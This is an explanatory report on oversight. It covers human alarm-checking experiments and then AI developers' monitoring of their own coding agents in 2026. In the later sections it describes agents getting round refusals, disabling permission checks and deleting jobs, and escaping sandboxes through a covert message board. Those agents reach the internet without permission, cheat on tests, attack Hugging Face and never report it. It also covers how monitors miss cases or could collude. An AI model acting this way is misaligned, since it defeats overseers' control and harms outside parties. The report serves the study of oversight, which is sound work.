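Critics of remote centres can point out that analysts do not know the plant. Al Rashdan and colleagues agree that people who know a machine may notice a smell or sound that no sensor records, and the failing feedwater pump in Saxena's study was found on a routine tour. GE's managers reply that a specialist at one site may see a particular failure once in a lifetime, while one at a centre may see it several times. Both points are reasonable, and they support keeping expertise both at the plant and at the centre.

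A more serious worry is that plant engineers will stop checking the data themselves. Dominion plans for the centre to "eliminate manual data trending" by system engineers, who would work on improving equipment instead. There is a good argument for this, since EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that technology specialists were spread too thin and that many maintenance programmes spent most of their time collecting data rather than analysing it.

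A monitoring centre saves engineers time, but if they stop reviewing their own trends, the plant loses a check. Suppose the centre catches 80% of slow faults and the engineers, working independently, catch 50%. Together they miss 10% (0.20 × 0.50). If the engineers stop, the share missed doubles to 20%. The engineers may also become worse at judging the notices the centre sends them. A utility could keep most of the time savings by having engineers review a few important trends before they see the centre's opinion.

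For now, periodic tests are another way to find faults. In May 2026 the NRC described its testing of plant components as traditionally prescriptive and periodic, and said it had been exploring how to use continuous monitoring in these programmes. If monitoring replaces some of the tests, there will be fewer chances to find faults that the model misses.

Neither analysts nor software can detect a fault that leaves no trace in the data. Dominion estimated that its existing data provided only about 66% of the value a centre could offer, and planned to add wireless sensors for vibration and motor current. Other blind spots don't require new sensors, only a model for the sensors already there. INL's software automatically groups sensors whose readings vary together, so it can cover systems that plants usually leave out. In the plant data, the software detected a condenser problem in four of these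 groups, although the researchers had not specified what or where the problem was.

Better models would have helped less at Davis-Besse. They might have flagged the rising leakage and the clogged filters much earlier, but no sensor measured the steel around nozzle 3, so someone would still have had to shut down the reactor and inspect its head.

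## Experiments on alarms and second checkers

A utility that has both a monitoring centre and its own engineers watching trends assumes that staff respond when an alarm or notice reaches them, and that a second checker catches what the first one misses. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly with students at simulated control panels. They found that people respond to alarms roughly as often as they expect the alarms to be true, and that a second checker often adds less than would be expected if the two checks were independent.

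### Alarms that are often false

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore an alarm after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993) measured it with 138 students at the University of Central Florida, who alternated between two tasks while alarms competed for their attention. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the condition, and their urgency was low, medium or high. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on how often students responded. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported the same percentages, but it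 is the published version of this work, not a replication.

Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and someone responds to a random 75% of them. They correctly respond to 56% of all alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and correctly ignore 6% (0.25 × 0.25), so they are right about 62% of the time. Someone who responded to every alarm would be right 75% of the time and would miss no true alarms.

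Whether to respond also depends on what each error costs. If a share r of alarms is true, a missed fault costs M and a wasted response costs C, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when

M / C > (1 − r) / r

When 25% of alarms are true, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than three times as much harm as a wasted response. In the earlier two-stage screening example, only 0.9% of the first screen's flags were real, so the ratio would have to exceed 110. After the analyst's review, 14% were real, so a ratio of about six would be enough. Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, points out that designers have had no guidance on where to set a warning's threshold beyond the assumption that people weigh the two errors equally, which they clearly should not do in a refinery.

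Even with the filtered list, an operator who showed probability matching would respond to a random 14% of the analyst's flags and so act on about one of the eight real faults. This is a worst case, because Bliss did not test alarms that unreliable and a real operator can compare an alarm with other readings. Access to the raw data can reduce the cry-wolf effect, but people who check every alarm have less time for other work.

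Researchers distinguish *compliance*, a person's readiness to respond when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, their willingness to assume that all is well while it is silent. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, whereas misses reduce reliance, because people who know that a system overlooks faults have to keep watching the readings themselves. Lowering an alarm's threshold to avoid misses may therefore make operators react more slowly to alarms and pay less attention between them.

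Two experiments on driving suggest that false alarms are especially harmful. In the first, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people detect hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable. The errors in that experiment were in the warnings' timing. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. But the experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

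### Following an automated aid that is wrong

An alarm only draws attention to a problem, but many control systems also recommend what to do. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on such advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an *omission error*, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or a *commission error*, when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

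In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates took part in a simplified flight simulation, with eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They had to use a joystick to keep a moving target centred, press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and respond when gauges went into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

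Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have exposed each mistake. They underestimated the aid's reliability, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

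The aid was still useful overall. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid made 83 correct responses and students without it made 72. On the 12 that it got wrong, students with the aid made about 5.6 correct responses and students without it made 11.8. The aid therefore added 11 correct responses and lost about 6. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, an aid that was wrong about 20% of the time would bring no benefit, although people might rely less on one that failed so often. This calculation also gives every event the same weight. If the events that the aid overlooks are the dangerous ones, even an aid that is wrong 12% of the time could do more harm than good.

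### Two people in front of the same aid

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether two-person crews make fewer of these errors than individuals. Of the 144 students, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. In the pairs, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch for events and worked through multiplication problems. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

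The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six, and crew size had no significant effect on either. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six) independently, both would miss fewer than 10% of them, or about 0.6 out of six. An improvement that large should have been easy to detect with 48 crews in each group. A small improvement could have gone undetected, and because the co-pilot also had sums to do, a pair did not have twice the attention of one person.

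Skitka also compared three kinds of training and tested a prompt that added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions. Neither the prompt nor telling students that they must check every instruction had any effect. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense because an instruction gives people something specific to check, whereas nothing tells them when to look for an unannounced event. Skitka and colleagues (2000) drew the same conclusions about crews and training in *Automation bias and errors*.

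In a parallel study at NASA, professional pilots working in pairs also made these errors. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits similar opportunities for error and varied how far they held the pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of the experimental condition checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing readings that would have supported their decision but had not appeared. Investigators who interview a control room crew after an accident face the same difficulty, which is a good reason to compare the crew's account with the plant's records.

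### Less checking when someone else is checking

A crew may perform no better than one person because its members make the same mistakes, or because each tries less hard. Psychologists call the second effect *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) by recording how often people looked at the evidence, as well as how many errors they made.

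The 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked for 48 minutes at a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One task was to watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, such as lowering the temperature. To check each diagnosis fully, participants had to click on two raw readings. They also had to order chemicals and exchange coolant. Some participants were solely responsible for the checking, while others shared it with a partner at the next workstation. The partners could not talk or see each other's screens, and they knew that only the team's result would count.

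Out of 144 diagnoses, participants working alone fully checked an average of 112, and those with a partner checked 85. Over the session, people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners checked slightly less. Together, the two members of a pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person.

The second person may still have helped. If two people had each independently checked 78% of the diagnoses, the rate for participants working alone, together they would have covered 95%, or about 137. The pairs achieved about half of that improvement, which an experiment with 36 people could not reliably distinguish from no improvement. They fell short because each member checked fewer diagnoses, not because both checked the same ones. Two people who each checked 59% of the diagnoses at random would have covered about 120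 between them, and the pairs did slightly better than that.

The system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether people would miss one. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments in which participants had to find failures. Those who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when participants who shared the task expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

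How much a 25% loss matters depends on how good the checkers are to begin with. If one person working alone finds a share s of failures, two people who each find 25% fewer, but otherwise work independently, will together find

1 − (1 − 0.75s)²

If one person alone finds 50%, the pair finds 61%. If one person finds 80%, the pair finds 84%, and above 89% the pair does worse than one person alone. A second checker who loafs is therefore least useful when the first is already good. Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under this assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

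The partner's ability also affects how hard people work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of double inspection when faults are rare, notes that earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable. A poor partner can even make people work harder. The study distinguishes blinded inspection from nonblinded inspection, in which the second inspector sees the first one's marks. It hypothesizes that in nonblinded inspection the second inspector is more likely to loaf, because the first expects someone to review the work while the second can see that the first is reliable. An engineer who reviews a good analyst's conclusions, or an employee who reviews the flags from an automated monitor, is in the second inspector's position.

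### How much a group should gain

Checkers who keep up their effort still have to combine their judgements. Robert Sorkin and his colleagues studied this using signal detection theory, which assumes each person receives noisy evidence about whether a fault is present. The person's *detectability*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a fault and the average without one, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If d′ is 1 and the person reports a fault whenever the evidence is above the midpoint between the two averages, they catch 69% of faults and wrongly flag 31% of healthy readings.

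*Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) calculates the best detection a group can achieve given its members' abilities. If n members are equally good and their errors are independent, the best method is to add up their evidence. The difference between the average total with a signal and the average without one grows n times, but the noise grows only √n times. The group's detectability is therefore √n × d′, where d′ is the detectability of one member. Two people with d′ = 1 reach 1.41 together, and four reach 2.

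Many organisations combine only the verdicts, not the evidence behind them. The table shows how well different rules perform when each person has d′ = 1 and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Faults caught | Healthy readings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 69% | 31% |
| Act if either of two people flags | 90% | 52% |
| Act only if both flag | 48% | 10% |
| Add up the evidence of both | 76% | 24% |

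Adding up two people's evidence improves both figures compared with one person's verdict, because a person who is nearly certain counts for more than one who is guessing. This works only if both people say how confident they are and their confidence matches their accuracy.

Group members also need to know which of them is better. Suppose one person has d′ = 2 and the other 0.5. If the group weights their evidence correctly, its detectability is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06, slightly above the stronger member's. If it weights them equally, its detectability is only (2 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.77, and it would do better to ignore the weaker member.

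Shared errors reduce the gain further. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the group's detectability becomes

d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ = 0.5, four people who each have a sensitivity of d′ = 1 reach a combined d′ of only 1.26. Adding more people can't raise it above 1.41, which two such people would reach if their errors were independent. The errors of the five identically trained operators at Davis-Besse were probably even more closely correlated.

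The voting rule also affects how well real groups perform. In Sorkin, West and Robinson's *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, each person saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules, as the theory predicts. With the figures in the table, requiring three votes out of five would catch 83% of faults and wrongly flag 17% of healthy readings. Requiring four would cut the false flags to 3% but catch only 51% of faults, if people did not become more willing to vote yes. The strictest rule is unanimity, which a plant uses if an operator, an engineer and a manager must all agree before it shuts down.

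Groups in such perceptual experiments generally do better than one person. Every member must look at a display and vote on it, so nobody can leave the looking to someone else. In Skitka's and Cymek's experiments, people had other work and decided for themselves when to check, which may explain why Skitka's findings seem to contradict the perceptual results. Sorkin's theory therefore describes what a group can gain once every member has examined the evidence, and an organisation has to make sure separately that they do.

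### From students to control rooms

Control rooms differ from the laboratory in ways that could make operators check either less or more than the students did. Skitka's students faced an event every 40 seconds, and the aid was wrong about once every five or six minutes. Operators may go for months without a serious fault, which probably makes it harder to keep checking. But errors had almost no consequences for the students, and *Effects of monetary reward and punishment on information checking behaviour* found in two studies that people checked more often and for longer, and made fewer errors, when money depended on the result. Rewards and punishments worked about equally well. Operators also know their plant better than a student can know a simulation after a few minutes of practice. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are in a working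 plant.

The cry-wolf effect has some support from the field. Operators at Longford left alarms on for hours because earlier ones had been harmless, though that case cannot show how often they would have responded to more reliable alarms.

The evidence for automation bias extends to professional pilots, though in simulated flights. The evidence on shared checking is narrower. Two earlier experiments also found that people check less when they believe a partner is checking too, but Manzey worked on both of them and on the 2016 study. Participants with moderately reliable partners did not loaf, so adding a second person does not inevitably cause loafing. The auditors at Davis-Besse who praised the cleaning on the basis of a written report appear to have been second checkers relying on the first, but nobody can tell whether they would have looked harder if they had been the only ones checking.

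Individual feedback is promising, but its effect is uncertain because holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. The two results may be compatible. According to Skitka, almost all research before her crew experiment had tested people working alone, and they have no effort to recover because they have not cut back in response to sharing a task.

An organisation can test its own reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. If an analyst passes on 58 flags, of which 8 are real, adding 10 planted faults raises the share worth acting on from 14% to 26%. The organisation can also use the planted cases to score each reviewer. Hiding the first verdict on some of the cases would show whether reviewers catch more when they judge for themselves.

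## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it uses one AI model to watch others. Its employees give tasks to *coding agents*, AI models that write and run code on their own. An agent can reach some of the company's internal systems and read the code for its own safeguards, which it may try to change. The employee is the front-line user, but someone who hands over an hour of work may see little of how the agent does it. OpenAI therefore has an automated monitor read the record of each session and send suspicious ones to people.

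### From a finished session to a human reviewer

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it reads a session after it has ended. The record contains the employee's instructions, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their results. It also includes the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces as it works. If an agent has deleted a file, this text may show whether it was tidying up or trying to get around a restriction.

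The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the employee wanted or with the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity, and sends the more serious ones for human review. It does this within 30 minutes of the end of the session, but OpenAI did not announce a similar limit for the people who receive the alerts.

OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the cases. Their findings can lead OpenAI to change its safeguards or its standing instructions to the agents. In one case, an agent was refused access and tried several ways around the restriction before using a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which reduced similar incidents but did not eliminate them.

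The reviewers could draw lessons from past events, as a shift technical advisor does, but they could not advise during an event because they reviewed the session after it had ended. Tarre does not mention any power to suspend an agent or withdraw an employee's access to one.

### What the alert figures show

OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of sessions, or more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest grade, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious behaviour, such as an agent coherently scheming against the company.

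About 0.005% of sessions raised a moderate alert if there were 20 million sessions, or 0.002% if there were 50 million. Either way, the reviewers received about 46 of these cases a week, few enough for two teams to examine properly.

The small share does not show how many cases the monitor missed. Suppose that 500 of the alerts were real misbehaviour. The monitor would have missed about 56 other cases if it catches 90% of all such cases, but 4,500 if it catches only 10%.

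Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions could in principle tell the two monitors apart, but it would be slow. Even with 4,500 missed cases among 20 million sessions, reviewers would have to read about 13,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting cases with known answers takes much less work. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed more tests of this kind before it could confidently measure the share of cases missed in ordinary traffic. The latest monitor scored perfectly on one existing test, in which agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

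Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was not monitored. That could still be up to 20,000 of 20 million sessions. If agents behaved the same way in those sessions as in the rest, monitoring them would have produced only about one moderate alert. But a setup that bypasses the monitor may also lack other controls, so the rate could be much higher.

### Employee reports as a test of the monitor

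OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, and had found others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If there were ten, a monitor that misses 26% of such cases would still have caught them all about one time in twenty. If there were a hundred, a monitor would have the same chance of catching them all if it misses 3%.

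A larger number would still be evidence only about misbehaviour that employees notice. They are likely to report a missing file or an unexpected message, but less likely to report a subtle flaw in code that appears to work, which the monitor may also overlook.

When an OpenAI researcher who works on the monitor presented it publicly, a reader objected that employee reports were an easy standard and asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher answered that an agent would have to come up with such an attack itself, and that the monitor should be able to detect such planning because the models' reasoning was readable and they seemed unable to control it. The researcher added that deliberate attacks on the monitor were now a high priority.

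This is a good way to catch an agent that plans its evasion in writing. It does not catch an agent that causes harm by mistake, because there is no plan to detect, and it fails if the monitor reads a harmful plan and classifies it as acceptable. It also depends on the reasoning staying readable in later models.

Employees can still notice problems in activity that is not monitored, as they did at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs,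 but has no record to confirm this.

### A model judging its own kind

Another objection was that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor agents from the same model family. If those models began to scheme, the monitor might collude with them by not reporting it. The researcher agreed that this was a concern OpenAI needed to measure, but thought the most powerful models were the better choice for now because a weaker monitor might not understand what a stronger agent is doing. Several monitors, including older models, also read each session.

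The misbehaviour OpenAI had found so far gives this choice some support, because it mostly came from agents that were too determined to finish a task, and a monitor has no obvious reason to conceal that. However, similar models can overlook the same things without colluding. Older models should make somewhat different errors, but they come from the same company and may share much of their training.

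Anthropic has looked for collusion more directly. In its alignment risk update of April 2026, it reported that its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also staged tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning.

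The manual reading is stronger evidence than the staged situations, because those were probably not very realistic and another Claude model did most of the grading. But the manual reading would also be unlikely to reveal collusion that happens once in many thousands of sessions.

### Stopping an agent during its work

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely only on reading its agents' sessions after they ended. It had begun limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026).

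Many existing controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would have approved. Staff at Davis-Besse had a similar problem when they handled each symptom separately. Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the case and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

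OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which risks more misses unless the monitor also becomes more accurate.

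The weak point is that the user decides whether the agent resumes. The user knows best what the task was supposed to involve, but also wants it finished. If most pauses are false alarms, users may start to approve resuming without much thought, as the experiments on the cry-wolf effect suggest. Someone from outside the project would be more independent, but slower and less familiar with the work.

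### A default action after 30 minutes

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and other model use involving tools. The company had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the greatest risks. The March figure of 99.9% therefore applied only to internal coding traffic.

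OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, the requirement covers every use of tools. The process has several steps:

1. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text in which a model writes.
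2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which study the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings up a concern.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

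The last step is a default action that reverses the usual burden of proof. Under OpenAI's rule, the work stops if a question is unresolved. At Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, Bert Dunn's warning changed nothing while his colleagues were still debating it. But OpenAI's rule applies only to the highest grade of alert, and an agent could still act for up to an hour after the system first flags the problem.

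The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. If the teams can clear nine out of ten false alarms in time, ten false alarms a week will stop one piece of work that has nothing wrong with it. A manager under pressure could avoid that by accepting weaker evidence that an alarm is false, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what evidence the teams treat as conclusive.

Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing goes to monitoring. If the monitored models use half of its computing, for example, monitoring adds about 10% to the total.

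In September OpenAI extended a similar arrangement to customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers automatically stop actions that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops, which is sensible because there may be no user present to review the action.

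When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the researcher's answer from the spring, which relied on the monitor being able to read an agent's plans.

It also makes another result harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour. Tests that look at what a model does are better evidence here. In one, an automated reviewer refused an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. Results like this support OpenAI's view that Astra is better behaved, at least in the situations the company tested.

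### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how it selects what its monitors read. In April it sampled 25% of the exchanges in which its most common agents took an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. Each sampled exchange includes the earlier conversation, so the monitor can detect a harmful step from a later exchange. If ten exchanges follow the step, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 94% at the higher rate (1 − 0.75¹⁰) and 2% at the lower rate. By the end of August Anthropic had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models.

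Software then discards 95% of the initial flags and summarises the worst cases, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. When Anthropic planted five test sessions in a day's traffic, the filter let four through, though five is too few to give a reliable rate. The filter also held back two incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

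An outside tester from METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. The monitors caught most of the tester's medium-effort strategies but almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic thought its model was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them.

Anthropic's staff report incidents on an internal messaging system and then decide how much effort to put into each. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. As with the grading of problems at Davis-Besse, a wrong first judgement could leave a serious fault without a proper investigation. Anthropic's description of this process includes no deadline for a response, and the company had not evaluated how well its investigations worked.

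Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

In some settings, Anthropic no longer waits for a reviewer before it intervenes. During its internal cyber tests, a classifier checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. On 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts, Anthropic also halted all its cyber evaluations after staff found that Claude might have reached the internet.

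Google DeepMind had a less developed system when it described its plans in June. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that a prototype had analysed a million coding tasks and sent its findings for human review. As at OpenAI, most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. Shah and Flynn name three measures of a monitoring system, the share of traffic it covers, the share of misbehaviour it catches and the time to respond, but give no values. They would accept delayed review for reversible, low-risk actions and want real-time blocking for the most dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* shows a plan to move from delayed alerts to access restrictions and the ability to shut an agent down.

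| Developer | Who reviews the flags | Published time limit | Who or what can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Two named teams | 30 minutes for the monitor, none for people | No stop power described |
| OpenAI, since August, for the gravest alerts | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to alert, then 30 to clear the alarm | The teams, who must pause if in doubt |
| Anthropic | Researchers, for about 50 sessions a week | None | A classifier, in cyber tests and some training |
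| Google DeepMind | People it does not identify | None | Automatic blocking and shutdown, partly still planned |

None of the three gives the number of reviewers, how long they usually take or how often a dismissed alert later proves to have been real. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information about their monitoring with an outside group, METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The companies could redact private information or withdraw without public notice, and METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them.

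## AI agents' intrusions in 2026 and the deadlines for reporting them

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. In early July they had dealt with one break-in on OpenAI's own systems, and they restarted the tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

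The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

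OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model has ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and many identified Hugging Face's systems as a possible source of information about how OpenAI scored the test.

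### Warnings before the attack

The sandboxes shared a service from which agents could download software packages. In May, some agents began using it as a message board to leave notes for each other. Late that month, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
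| Late May | An agent on the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Unknown |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | A security monitoring tool, then on-call responders | Traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs of a break-in after the package service crashed | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the service offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
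| 17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement | OpenAI staff | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | The security monitoring tool, then incident responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

On 27 June, responders analysed the alert well, working out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the package service as a message board and to move around the network. But the agents had gained administrator access to the service on 26 June, and responders found the evidence of this only after the service crashed on 4 July.

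They then revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The rebuild also wiped the message board. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July. By that evening the agents had a new board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

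### Why the tests continued

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but does not explain why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June. One likely reason is that the agents' job was to break into systems. A network scan would be alarming in most parts of a company, but during a hacking test it can look like part of the test. Operators at Longford had a similar problem after the plant changed its process, because alarms from the absorbers were no longer a sign that anything was wrong.

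The failure on 5 July is clearer. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or understand how much the agents were cooperating. OpenAI therefore treated the break-in as an ordinary security problem with a flawed service and a shared password. Fixing these did not change the agents' behaviour. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first board was available, and OpenAI later found that some of its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

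No single team had a full view of what had happened. A security engineer would see a compromised server, while a model-behaviour researcher might see agents learning to cheat together. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and that assessing it could require several specialist teams. At Davis-Besse, different staff had likewise dealt with different symptoms of the same leak.

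The best chance to prevent the attack was between 5 and 7 July, after the crash, when the tests were already paused and responders had evidence of a serious break-in. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until someone explained how agents that were meant to be isolated had shared information. Stopping the test on 27 June would have interrupted the agents, but OpenAI could have restarted it a few days later without having learned much.

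The automated monitor that reads the reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents did not cover these tests. OpenAI claims that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI already knew what the system had to find when it made this assessment. A page would also have helped only if the responders had acted on it, and the people who received the alert on 27 June did not stop anything.

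OpenAI's new rule might have changed that decision. It requires teams to pause an activity if they cannot clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes. On 27 June the responders had established that the alarm was real, so the rule would have required a pause if someone had given it the highest grade.

None of the agents reported the misconduct to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. One called for urgent containment, but only on the agents' own board. Giving agents a channel for reports would take little effort but would probably not have been enough here, because over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, and many knew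 the attack was outside their task.

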